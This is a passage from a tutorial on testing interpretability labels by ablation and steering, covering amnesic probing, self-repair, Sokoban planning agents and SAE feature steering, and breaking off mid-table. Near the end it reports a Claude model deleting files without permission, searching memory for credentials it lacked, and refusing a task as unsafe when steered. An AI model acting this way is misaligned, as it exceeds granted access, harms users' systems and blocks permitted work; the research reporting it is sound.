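| Kind of ablation | Replacement c | Result h′ | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | (0, 4) | Zero is a common value, as for an SAE feature |
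| Mean | The average, 2 | (2, 4) | Ordinary values cluster around the average |
| Resampled | The value on another input, say 1 | (1, 4) | The dimension has a few distinct values |
| Repeated projection | 0 along every direction a probe can find | Depends on the directions | The concept is spread over several directions |

If this dimension always lies between 1 and 3 on real inputs, (2, 4) looks like an ordinary state. But the later layers never received anything like (0, 4) in training, so their response to it may reveal little about how they normally use the dimension. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) calls the zero point arbitrary and prefers mean and resampled values because they keep the model closer to its usual activations. Replacing a value with either one removes only information that varies across the chosen inputs. If a researcher recorded the delivery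 robot only at night, mean ablation would replace each value with the night-time average, leaving in place any information that it was night.

An average can also be a value that never occurs. The robot's dimension z is always +1 or −1, but its average is 0. Resampling sets z to +1 or −1 at random, so the direct robot, whose speed control uses z, slows half the time whether it is dark or light. Its overall rate of slowing stays at 0.5, but the difference between dark and light falls from 0.8 to 0. The right measure is therefore how much the behaviour still depends on the concept. Resampling is also noisy, so each input needs many draws.

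Projecting out a direction v is zero ablation along it, because setting c = 0 in the formula gives h′ = h − (h·v)v. When v combines several activations, the projection changes all of them. If h = (3, 4) and v = (0.8, 0.6), then h·v is 4.8 and h′ is (−0.84, 1.12). Researchers often divide each activation by its standard deviation before training a probe. As *Refit the Probe* points out, they must then divide the probe's weights by the same numbers before projecting, or they will remove a different direction from the one they tested.

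Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can harm performance: deleting information the model needed, and "spoofing", or inserting false information. Spoofing makes the model treat the input as a different one or gives it contradictory signals. To reduce it, they search for the constant replacement that harms performance least. They tested GPT-2-small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the best constant did 11 per cent as much harm as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under those methods therefore came from the replacement value. The components were whole attention heads and layers, so the figures may differ for a single direction.

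### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned ablation into a test of whether a model uses the information a probe can read from it. In *Amnesic Probing*, they asked whether BERT, a Google language model that predicts words from their context, uses grammatical information to make those predictions. Researchers have since ablated concepts in language models and in a Go-playing agent.

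They removed each property by iterative nullspace projection (INLP). This method trains a linear probe, projects out the directions the probe uses, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no probe does clearly better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how often BERT's final step still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94 per cent of the time.

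| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

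Probes detected phrase boundaries accurately, but removing the boundary information did not hurt task performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal on the task was close to zero (0.085, p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to detect anything but a very strong correlation, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence than the correlation that high probe accuracy does not imply an effect on the task.

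That example covers only runs in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase-end information lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while random removal lowered it only to 57.3. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when the word is hidden and none when it is visible.

They also checked whether the missing property was responsible for the damage by giving the true labels back to the model and retraining its final step. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7 per cent for every property except grammatical role, where it reached only 73.8. Removing grammatical role had evidently destroyed other information, which is unsurprising because the procedure removed 738 directions and BERT's layers have only 768 dimensions.

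Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests. They compared INLP with mean projection, which removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activations and the average of all the others. They gave each method its own random control, which removed the same number of directions.

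| Property | INLP (%) | Random, same number (%) | Mean projection (%) | Random, same number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more harm than INLP, so the INLP results were not evidence that BERT used them. Mean projection removed only 41 and 45 directions for the same two properties, and its random-direction controls did almost no harm. BERT does seem to use part of speech, but the loss attributable to it is closer to 29 points than 80. LEACE, which provably prevents any linear probe from recovering the concept, gave similar results.

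### Matching the controls

A random direction of the same length can still be a weak control, because a layer's activations may vary a great deal along the labelled direction and hardly at all along the random one. Removing the random direction then changes almost nothing. *Refit the Probe* therefore used only random directions along which the activations varied as much as along the probe's direction, to within 20 per cent. In every case tested, removing the probe's direction did more harm than removing any of the 200 controls.

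*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction linked to what it calls derailing, an unusual kind of response in language models. Its controls were random directions matched only in length. Removing the fitted direction cut derailed answers from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed answers. To check that the controls had an effect, the study also counted the answers whose text changed. Removing a random direction changed 42 and 44 of the 50, and removing the fitted direction changed all 50 in both halves, which suggests that it was a somewhat larger disturbance.

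Researchers also need to check that the ablation removed the concept. Rerunning the original probe is not enough, because the ablation may have removed only what that probe reads and left the same information elsewhere. Tiwari and colleagues found with their truth probe that the removals that most disturb a probe's reading do not necessarily change the most answers.

The remedy is to train a new probe on the ablated activations. After mean projection, new probes for fine-grained part of speech scored 16.7 per cent, down from 90.0 and close to the 13.2 per cent expected from always guessing the most common tag. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a new probe could still read the concept perfectly well after the researchers removed a single direction. The paper calls that ablation "uninterpretable rather than negative", because the model could still have used the remaining information.

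### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2025) turns these checks into scores. Completeness measures how thoroughly an intervention changes the targeted concept, and selectivity measures how little it changes other concepts.

They tested BERT on sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the model must choose between "locks" and "lock". The targeted concept was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural. The other concept was whether the noun just before the gap ("keys") is singular or plural, which should not affect the verb. They trained separate "validation probes" for the two concepts on data where the concepts were independent, and compared the probes' outputs before and after each intervention.

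Let δ be the distance between two sets of probabilities, defined as half the sum of the absolute differences between them. If a concept has k possible values, a perfect removal should leave the validation probe giving each value the same probability, 1/k. The scores are

completeness C = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) × δ(output after removal, equal probabilities)

selectivity S = 1 − δ(output after, output before)/m, for the other concept

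reliability R = 2CS/(C + S),

where m is the largest distance possible from the original output. For an intervention that writes in the opposite value instead of removing the concept, C is 1 − δ(output after, certainty of the new value).

Suppose that after a removal the probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.8 and "plural" 0.2. The distance from equal probabilities is 0.3, so completeness is C = 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If the output for the other noun moves from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2 and m is 0.9, so selectivity is S = 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78. Reliability, the harmonic mean of C and S, is then 0.53. It is low when either score is low. A removal that changes nothing has perfect selectivity, but if the probe was confident to begin with, completeness is near 0 and so is reliability.

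The table gives each method's best reliability in BERT's final layer, from the 2024 version of the study.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the concept by repeated projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the fewest directions that defeat a linear probe | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Uses INLP's directions to write in the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
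| FGSM | Adjusts activations until a non-linear probe reads the opposite value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | The same, by another search method | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | The same, by a combination of searches | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Canby and colleagues found that, for every method, strengthening an intervention raised its completeness but eventually lowered its selectivity. More complete and reliable interventions also had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. AlterRep did best in the last three of the 12 layers, while the three non-linear methods did best in the first nine. The version published in 2025 makes the stronger claim that non-linear methods are "almost always more reliable" than linear ones.

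The low scores for removal are open to dispute. INLP and AlterRep use the same probes, yet their completeness differs by a factor of three. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is the concept of removal itself. A singular subject can be made plural, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither. The validation probes were not trained on such a state, so their outputs on it may be arbitrary.

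A newly trained probe shows whether any information about the concept remains after the ablation, while a validation probe shows whether something trained on ordinary activations would still pick the concept up. The model's own later layers are like the validation probe, since nobody retrains them after the ablation. The evidence comes from one small model and one grammatical task, but it is a good reason to follow a removal with a test that writes in a different value.

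### When nothing changes

An ablation may have no effect because a redundant copy carries the same information, as in the robot with two darkness signals. Only removing both copies at once shows that such a robot uses the signal.

Networks can also compensate for an ablation during the run. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind language model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport a named athlete played. When they replaced the output of one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words) with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. In their examples, layer 20 partly made up for the loss of layer 18.

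They found a second kind of compensation in the late MLP layers, which process each word position separately. These layers normally reduce the score of the leading answer, but reduced it less after the ablation. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score, so the change in the final output reflected less than a third of that layer's contribution.

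Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They defined

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's own contribution.

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in several model families, but its size varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

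Some of this compensation happens because the network divides its activations by their overall size before producing an answer. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the division boosts everything that remains. By a rough estimate, this made up for 30 per cent of a head's contribution on average. Zero ablation distorts the size most, so Rushing and Nanda advise against it, or suggest holding the divisor fixed.

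A later layer may also have been cancelling part of the removed component's effect all along. If one component adds x to a score and another responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found similar cancelling in models that had not been ablated. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to write a vector that partly opposed the one from the layer before, with an average cosine of about −0.2. In such cases, a small ablation effect can accurately measure the component's net contribution, even though its direct output is large.

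These studies removed or measured whole layers and heads. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues left open whether networks compensate in the same way for the loss of a single feature. Self-repair could therefore explain a null result, but that explanation needs its own evidence. Researchers can look for self-repair by recording how later layers change after the ablation, or by holding those layers at their original values.

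*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines which SAE features in Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT distinguish its default assistant from the characters the model plays. The researchers decided not to rely on ablation because removing one feature can fail to reveal its role. An SAE may split a concept over several features, so the others still represent it when one is removed. The model also uses the same information at several positions in the text, and can work it out again from a position the ablation didn't touch. In a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers had tied to it, so they steered with each feature in both directions instead.

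Their reasons are plausible, but they did not test them by removing groups of related features or by ablating at every position. Without those tests, the null results could equally mean that the features can produce the behaviour when amplified but normally contribute little to it. The paper warns against treating its main features as necessary for the behaviour.

When an ablation leaves the behaviour unchanged, a positive control can rule out the possibility that no edit at that point in the network could have changed it. *Knocked Off Course* (2026), a study of robot controllers, tested a direction for the robot's rotation alongside 20 random ones. As a positive control, it also edited the same point in the network along a direction for the target's bearing, to see whether any edit there could alter the robot's turning.

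### When a lot changes

A large drop is equally easy to misread, because damage to a network's general machinery harms almost everything it does. Random controls don't fully protect against this. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the components that five language models rely on in each of six tasks, including addition and science questions. They scored a set of components by

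necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the task's set)/normal accuracy.

If accuracy is normally 90 per cent but falls to 84 with the random set removed and to 30 with the task's set removed, necessity is 0.6. Most sets of attention heads and MLP blocks scored clearly above zero. Li and Subramani then removed a different task's set. With one of their two methods for choosing components, this did almost as much harm as removing the task's own set, differing by 0.7 percentage points on average. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.

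The sets overlapped heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six sets shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. A random set misses most of these shared components, so it is an easy baseline to beat. Li and Subramani add that the overlap may be real because the model may reuse the same operations for many tasks. In that case the components do matter, but a name such as "the addition circuit" is too narrow.

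Removing smaller units had more specific effects. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance on that task by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neurons, and a preliminary test with SAE features gave a similar result. A labelled direction may be just as specific, but the researcher has to show it. For the robot's darkness dimension, showing this means checking that the robot still steers, avoids obstacles and finds the right door after the ablation, and that removing its battery-level dimension does not also stop it from slowing down at night.

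### The order of steps

1. Confirm on new episodes that a probe can read the concept, and decide in advance which behaviour should change and in which direction.
2. Record the dimension's ordinary range and choose a replacement within it. Repeat the test with a second kind of replacement, since a result that appears only with zeros is suspect.
3. Ablate, then train a new probe on the altered activations, at that layer and at later ones. If it still succeeds, remove more directions or positions before interpreting the behaviour.
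4. Compare the effect with those of many random directions matched in number and variance, and with the removal of an unrelated concept.
5. Measure the behaviour separately where the concept is present and where it is absent, along with abilities that the label gives no reason to expect to change.
6. If nothing changes, run a positive control, then remove suspected copies together and check the later layers for compensation.

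The write-up should give the layer, the positions, the replacement value and the number of directions removed, since changing any of these can change the result. It should also give the new probe's accuracy alongside chance accuracy, and the average and full spread of the random controls. If the result is null and the concept is still readable, a researcher can report only that removing these particular directions had no measurable effect.

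## Steering along the dimension

Steering tests whether raising or lowering a dimension's value produces more or less of a behaviour. It can change behaviour even when ablation does not, as with the robot that has two redundant darkness signals.

### Setting up the experiment

While the model runs, the researcher takes a direction v of length 1 and replaces a layer's activations h with

h′ = h + c·v,

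where c is the strength. This raises the dimension's value, h·v, by c, or lowers it if c is negative. The old value stays in the sum, so the same strength can produce an ordinary state on one input and a strange one on another. The delivery robot's z is −1 in daylight and +1 in the dark. Adding 2 in daylight gives +1, the usual night-time value. Adding 2 at night gives +3, a value that never occurred in training.

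The label should guide the choice of positions. If a dimension describes one square of a board, researchers should change it at that square, whereas they often steer a language model at every word. The layer is harder to choose because later layers may undo a change made too early, while a change close to the output can force an action and bypass the computation that normally leads to it. Testing several layers shows how much the result depends on the layer.

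The right range for the steering strength c differs between models. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that activations at the steered layer had an average length of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B but only 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A strength of 10 is therefore a large push in Llama but a negligible one in Qwen. Giving c as a fraction of the average length makes results easier to compare. It is also important to compare c with the dimension's own range, because a push that is small relative to the whole activation can still take one dimension far outside its usual values.

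Steering at a single strength is a weak test of a label, because the label implies a pattern across strengths. If the speed control uses z as a darkness signal, the robot should slow down more often as c rises from negative to positive, until the effect levels off or the robot breaks down.

The researcher repeats the sweep with many random directions of the same length to find out how much of the change steering in any direction would have caused. The spread of the random directions' effects matters as well as the average, because the labelled direction's effect has to stand out from those of individual random directions. In one of the evaluation-awareness experiments, a random direction had nearly as large an effect as the labelled one.

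The researcher also needs separate measures of coherence and side effects, because the number of slow journeys would rise even if steering had merely damaged the robot.

### Steering a Sokoban agent onto the longer route

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban well without the tree search that AlphaZero uses to look ahead. They wanted to know whether the network had learned to plan internally. Each of its three layers is an 8-by-8 grid that matches the board, with 32 activations per square, and all three run three times before every move.

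The researchers chose two concepts for each square. "Agent approach direction" is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. "Box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". Both concepts describe the future, so the researchers could assign the correct values only after watching the rest of the episode.

The researchers trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others, scoring them with macro F1 because "never" is the right answer for most squares. Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the raw board. Letting a probe see the eight neighbouring squares helped considerably on the raw board but made little difference on the activations, apparently because the network had already brought the relevant information together at each square. When the researchers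 made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the probes' scores rose as the network kept running, as they would if the network were improving a plan.

To test whether the agent used these dimensions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without steering, the agent takes the short route. In the agent-path levels, it has to walk to a distant area that contains all the boxes and targets. In the box-path levels, it has to push one box to a target along one of the two routes. They made 25 levels of each type and produced 200 by rotating and reflecting them, so the 200 levels are not all independent cases.

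A probe has a list of weights for each value of its concept, and the researchers used these lists as steering vectors. At every step they added the "never" weights to squares on the short route. They also added the weights for one direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had gone that way. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route, so that a breakdown in the agent's behaviour would not be mistaken for a change of plan.

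As a control, they repeated the procedure with the weights of untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives average success rates over five probes of each kind, with standard deviations.

| Layer | Agent path, trained (%) | Agent path, random (%) | Box path, trained (%) | Box path, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
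| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The random probes' success rates varied widely, which is not visible from the averages alone. At layer 3, the five rates have a mean of 27.8 per cent and a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one must be about 69 per cent or higher. This means that at least one set of random weights made the agent take the long way round in most of the agent-path levels.

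This may be because the levels have only two routes, so any change that spoils the short one leaves the agent with the long one, whether or not the change represents "never" in the network. The trained probes succeeded much more consistently, which is good evidence that their directions matter. The evidence is clearest for box paths at layer 3, because random weights almost never worked there. At layer 1, the trained probes' advantage on box paths is much smaller, and five random probes are too few to show how often random weights would match it.

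Bush and colleagues also read the agent's plan from its activations after steering. In their examples, the plan had changed to the long route, so steering had not simply forced one move at a time. During training, the probes' scores rose along with the agent's ability to benefit from extra thinking time. This correlation is weaker evidence than the steering result, because training improves many abilities at once.

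### What the path channels added

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan of a separately trained network of the same design without using probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 store paths. For example, a high activation at a square in one of the box channels means that the agent will push a box from that square in the channel's direction.

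They first erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and to a random 37 path channels by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. They then changed the activations in each group during 10,000 recorded moves and counted how often this made the agent take a targeted alternative action.

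| What the researchers changed | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next action to the output | 99.7 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Probe directions for box movement | 82.5 |
| Probe directions for agent movement | 20.7 |

The strongest steering effect is not always the most informative one. The channels closest to the output have the highest score, but they encode only the next action, so controlling them shows little about planning.

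These figures seem to conflict with the earlier study, in which steering the agent's path worked better than steering a box's path. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the agent-movement channels affect behaviour only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and that these figures include moves where it was pushing one. In the earlier agent-path levels, the agent was walking to the boxes with nothing to push, so the two results are consistent. "Agent movement" is therefore a partial label, because the channels carry the agent's path but control its actions only some of the time.

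The later study also found that the network represents information the original concepts leave out. "Box push direction" covers only the next push from each square, so a probe for it would miss any later push. When two boxes are due to cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the second push in a separate long-term channel well before the first push happens.

Because the plan lies in individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could see how the network builds it by looking at the weights between those channels. The weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, while negative values at obstacles cut off paths that lead nowhere. Bush and colleagues had inferred this two-way search by watching the plans develop. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10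 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. They found similar channels and weights in four more networks. Both the computation that produces the dimension and the effects of steering it now support the label.

### A feature with two voices

Researchers usually check an SAE label by steering one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compare this to looking at a single cell of a grid whose columns are strengths and whose rows are a single feature, several features together and a random direction.

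One feature of Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active in sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 96 answers at each steering strength. They also varied the steering strength of a feature labelled "humans creating art" and counted the resulting answers that contained philosophical vocabulary.

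| Strength c | "AI self-disclaimer": answers with a disclaimer (%) | "Humans creating art": answers with philosophical vocabulary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1 | 0 |
| −500 | 72.9 | 9.7 |
| 0 | 87.5 | 50.0 |
| +500 | 34.4 | 98.6 |
| +1,000 | 0 | 91.7 |

Steering the art feature in opposite directions has roughly opposite effects, as it should if the feature is a single dimension. Disclaimers, however, become rarer when the disclaimer feature is steered in either direction. At +500 the model often replaced them with a contemplative voice, and in one answer it called itself "deep in contemplation and introspection". A researcher who had tested only negative strengths would have concluded that the label was right.

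A fall in the labelled behaviour at high strength can also mean that the model has broken down. Philosophical vocabulary almost disappeared at +1,000 for a third feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", which seemed to fit the same pattern, but 88.9 per cent of those answers were repeated words or nonsense. Even in the contemplative voice, only a minority of answers were fully coherent.

In Gemma-2-2B, a cleaner example, steering a similar feature to −200 lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent and raised the share written as "we" from 5.6 to 100 per cent. The text stayed about as varied as normal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes where the feature is usually active but not what the direction does. That holds for the strengths they tested, which they set by the length of the whole activation rather than by the feature's own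 usual values. The "we" voice may therefore appear only at values the feature never reaches on its own.

They also screened the 50 features that best distinguished Qwen's introspective answers, using a rule they set beforehand, and found no other coherent switch. This doesn't show that such switches are rare, because steering strong enough to change the model's style had usually already damaged its text.

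### Features pushed together

Suppressing any one of the disclaimer feature, a "philosophy of mind" feature or a "wonder" feature at a strength of −500 left Qwen's answers to unrelated requests intact. Suppressing all three at −500 damaged the answers, and some recipes kept their headings and layout but had meaningless codes instead of ingredients and quantities. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen interpret this as redundancy, in which the model can use the other two features when one is missing.

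But steering along three features at once makes a larger push than steering along one at the same strength. Three perpendicular directions of length 1 sum to a vector of length √3, or about 1.73, and these three, which overlap slightly, sum to one of length 1.91. At a strength of −500, the joint push is therefore about 955 long, so the fair comparison is with one feature at −1,000. The researchers also compared it with 50 random directions at −1,000 and with five other sets of three features, which they chose because they were active in ordinary answers but had no special link to introspection.

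| What the researchers pushed | Answers with placeholder codes | Variety of wording (unsteered = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Philosophy of mind" alone, −1,000 | 1 of 90 | 0.65 |
| The three features together, −500 | 7 of 72 | 0.56 |
| Random directions, −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 | 0.65 |
| Five other sets of three, −500 | 0 of 360 | 0.30 to 1.17 |

The placeholder codes are clearly linked to these three features, since random pushes of the same size almost never produced them. The evidence for redundancy is weaker, because when the pushes are the same size, the difference between one feature and three is seven answers against one, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. At that size, pushing each feature alone also spoiled the model's explanation of a car engine.

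Matching the sizes also changed a result for amplification. At +500, the three features together put philosophical vocabulary into 88.9 per cent of answers about recipes, engines and tyres, while the "philosophy of mind" feature alone put it into none. At +1,000, that feature alone put it into 55.6 per cent.

The random directions reduced the variety of the model's wording by about a third, as much as suppressing the philosophy feature did. The five other sets of features produced loops and other broken text in 8.3 to 54.2 per cent of answers, compared with 4.2 per cent for the original three. A control direction shows what a push of that size does in general, which can include damaging the model's output.

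### Coherence checks that miss the damage

Steering studies commonly check for broken text by looking for very short answers and immediate repetition. The detector that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used flags an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row or contains a long run of one character. A model that keeps reusing the same few phrases passes this check. When the researchers amplified the three Qwen features together at +500, the detector flagged none of the answers, although every answer repeated itself and the wording was only 35% as varied as normal.

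They measured variety by dividing the number of different words in an answer by its total word count. Longer texts score lower, so the comparison should use unsteered answers to the same prompts. They also counted how many answers never repeated a five-word sequence.

Another common check measures how probable the steered text is under the unsteered model. It flagged the placeholder recipes that the repetition detector missed. But it also penalises a genuine change of style, because the unsteered model rarely writes in the new style. A researcher who relied on this check alone could discard the cases in which steering worked best.

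Steering doesn't always damage the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, amplifying one feature brought its characteristic vocabulary into 50 to 80 per cent of unrelated answers, and the wording was slightly more varied than normal. The change in content is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of broken output.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The same push along the dimension can work in one sentence and fail in another. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why by splitting the effect of a small push into three factors.

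Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token. Let r be a list with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for the rest, so that r·p is the total probability of the concept's words. Before computing probabilities, the model gives every token a score. Let Jv be the list of changes in those scores for a small step along v. J is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each score responds to each activation. For a small strength c,

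change in r·p ≈ c × σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv).

Here σₚ is a standard deviation over the vocabulary and Corrₚ a correlation, both of which weight each token by its probability. The factors are:

- *Capacity*, σₚ(Jv), measures how much the push changes the scores relative to one another. A push that raises every score equally has no capacity, because the probabilities stay the same.
- *Responsiveness*, σₚ(r), measures how much room the concept has to move in this context. If the concept's words have a total probability q, it equals √(q(1 − q)). It is highest, at 0.5, when q is one half, and falls to about 0.03 when q is 0.001 or 0.999.
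- *Alignment*, Corrₚ(r, Jv), measures whether the push favours the concept's words over the others.

Suppose a model can continue with "cannot" (probability 0.2), "sure" (0.5) or "well" (0.3), and only "cannot" expresses refusal. A push raises the scores of "cannot" and "sure" by 1 per unit of strength and does not change the score of "well". Capacity is 0.46, responsiveness is 0.40 and alignment is 0.33, so their product is 0.06. At a strength of 0.1, the probability of "cannot" rises by about 0.006. If the push raised the score of "sure" by 2 per unit instead, the product would be −0.04, and the model would become less likely to refuse even though the score of "cannot" had risen.

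Shafran and Geva tested the formula with 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 16,000 passages of web text. They made each direction by subtracting the average activation on neutral text from the average on text about the concept. For each factor, they compared the top and bottom quarters of cases. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness by 95 per cent. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that pushing towards a concept suppressed its words.

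Some reduction was inevitable, because a product is small when one of its factors is small. The formula is accurate only for tiny pushes, but the experiment shows that it is still a useful guide at practical strengths. The experiment also shows how much a direction's effect varies between contexts. The researchers computed the most effective direction for each concept separately in different contexts, and in most of the models these directions had cosines below 0.2 with one another.

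The effect of a push also depends on where in the text it is applied. Shafran and Geva gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and pushed it along a direction for "green". Capacity was highest at the last word, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Pushing at "green" changed the probability of the answer "green" by an estimated 3.2 times as much as pushing at the last word.

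Across the models, while the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the probability added by steering went to tokens that were already in the model's top 2.5 per cent. A steering test may therefore fail because the behaviour was very unlikely in that context, even if the model uses the feature elsewhere. Using prompts where the behaviour is possible but uncertain is a fairer test of the label.

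The usual control, a random direction of the same length, is weak because labelled directions tend to change the output more. Directions from average differences had a median capacity 90.4 per cent higher than random directions of the same length, and those from linear probes had a median capacity 37.6 per cent higher. A labelled direction can therefore outperform a random one whatever it represents. A stricter control would adjust the strength of each random push until it changed the model's probabilities by as much overall as the labelled direction did.

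Shafran and Geva built better steering directions by training probes that could use only the 128 directions with the most capacity. Median steering scores, which combine expression of the concept with fluency, rose by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. Ordinary probes therefore put some of their weight on directions that predict the concept but barely affect the output.

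The method needs a list of words that express the concept. Such a list is easy to write for colours or places, but much harder for an agent's decision to delete a file or tell a lie, because no particular word marks the behaviour.

### Developers' tests on their own models

In a study of emotion vectors, which are directions for concepts such as "calm" or "fear", Anthropic asked a Claude model to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which ranged from earning someone's trust to helping defraud elderly people. The vectors' activations predicted which activities the model preferred. Steering with a vector while the model read an option also changed its preference for that option, and pleasant emotions made the option more attractive.

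Anthropic later used emotion vectors to study destructive actions in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. In some of the company's own coding sessions, the model had done things such as deleting files without permission. The researchers cut each transcript just before the destructive step and had an earlier version of the model continue from there while they steered it. They recorded how often it stopped to think and how often it acted destructively.

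Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model think less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. Anthropic built the emotion vectors from stories about characters who feel each emotion, so "peaceful" may accurately describe what activates that vector, but someone relying on the label alone would have predicted the wrong effect on the agent.

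Anthropic suggests that pleasant emotions push the model to act at once, while unpleasant ones make it stop and consider the risks. In unsteered sessions, pleasant-emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before comparable harmless steps, which supports this account. But the experiment doesn't establish that reduced thinking caused the destructive actions, because steering could have changed both separately. Steering while holding the amount of thinking fixed would help settle this.

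Anthropic reports the difference between the effects of steering in the positive and negative directions, with confidence intervals across scenarios. Taking the difference cancels any damage that steering causes equally in both directions. Anthropic reports no results for random directions in this experiment. The differences for random directions should average out to zero, but a single random direction could still produce a large one. Without a sample of them, it is hard to tell how unusual the emotion vectors' effects are.

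A second experiment in the system card shows why researchers need to steer in both directions. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials for a task and started searching the computer's memory for them. An SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Steering the feature down made the model do the task by ordinary means. Steering it up also reduced the searching, but the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue.

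| Direction of steering | Credential search | What the model did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Less frequent | Pursued the task by ordinary means |
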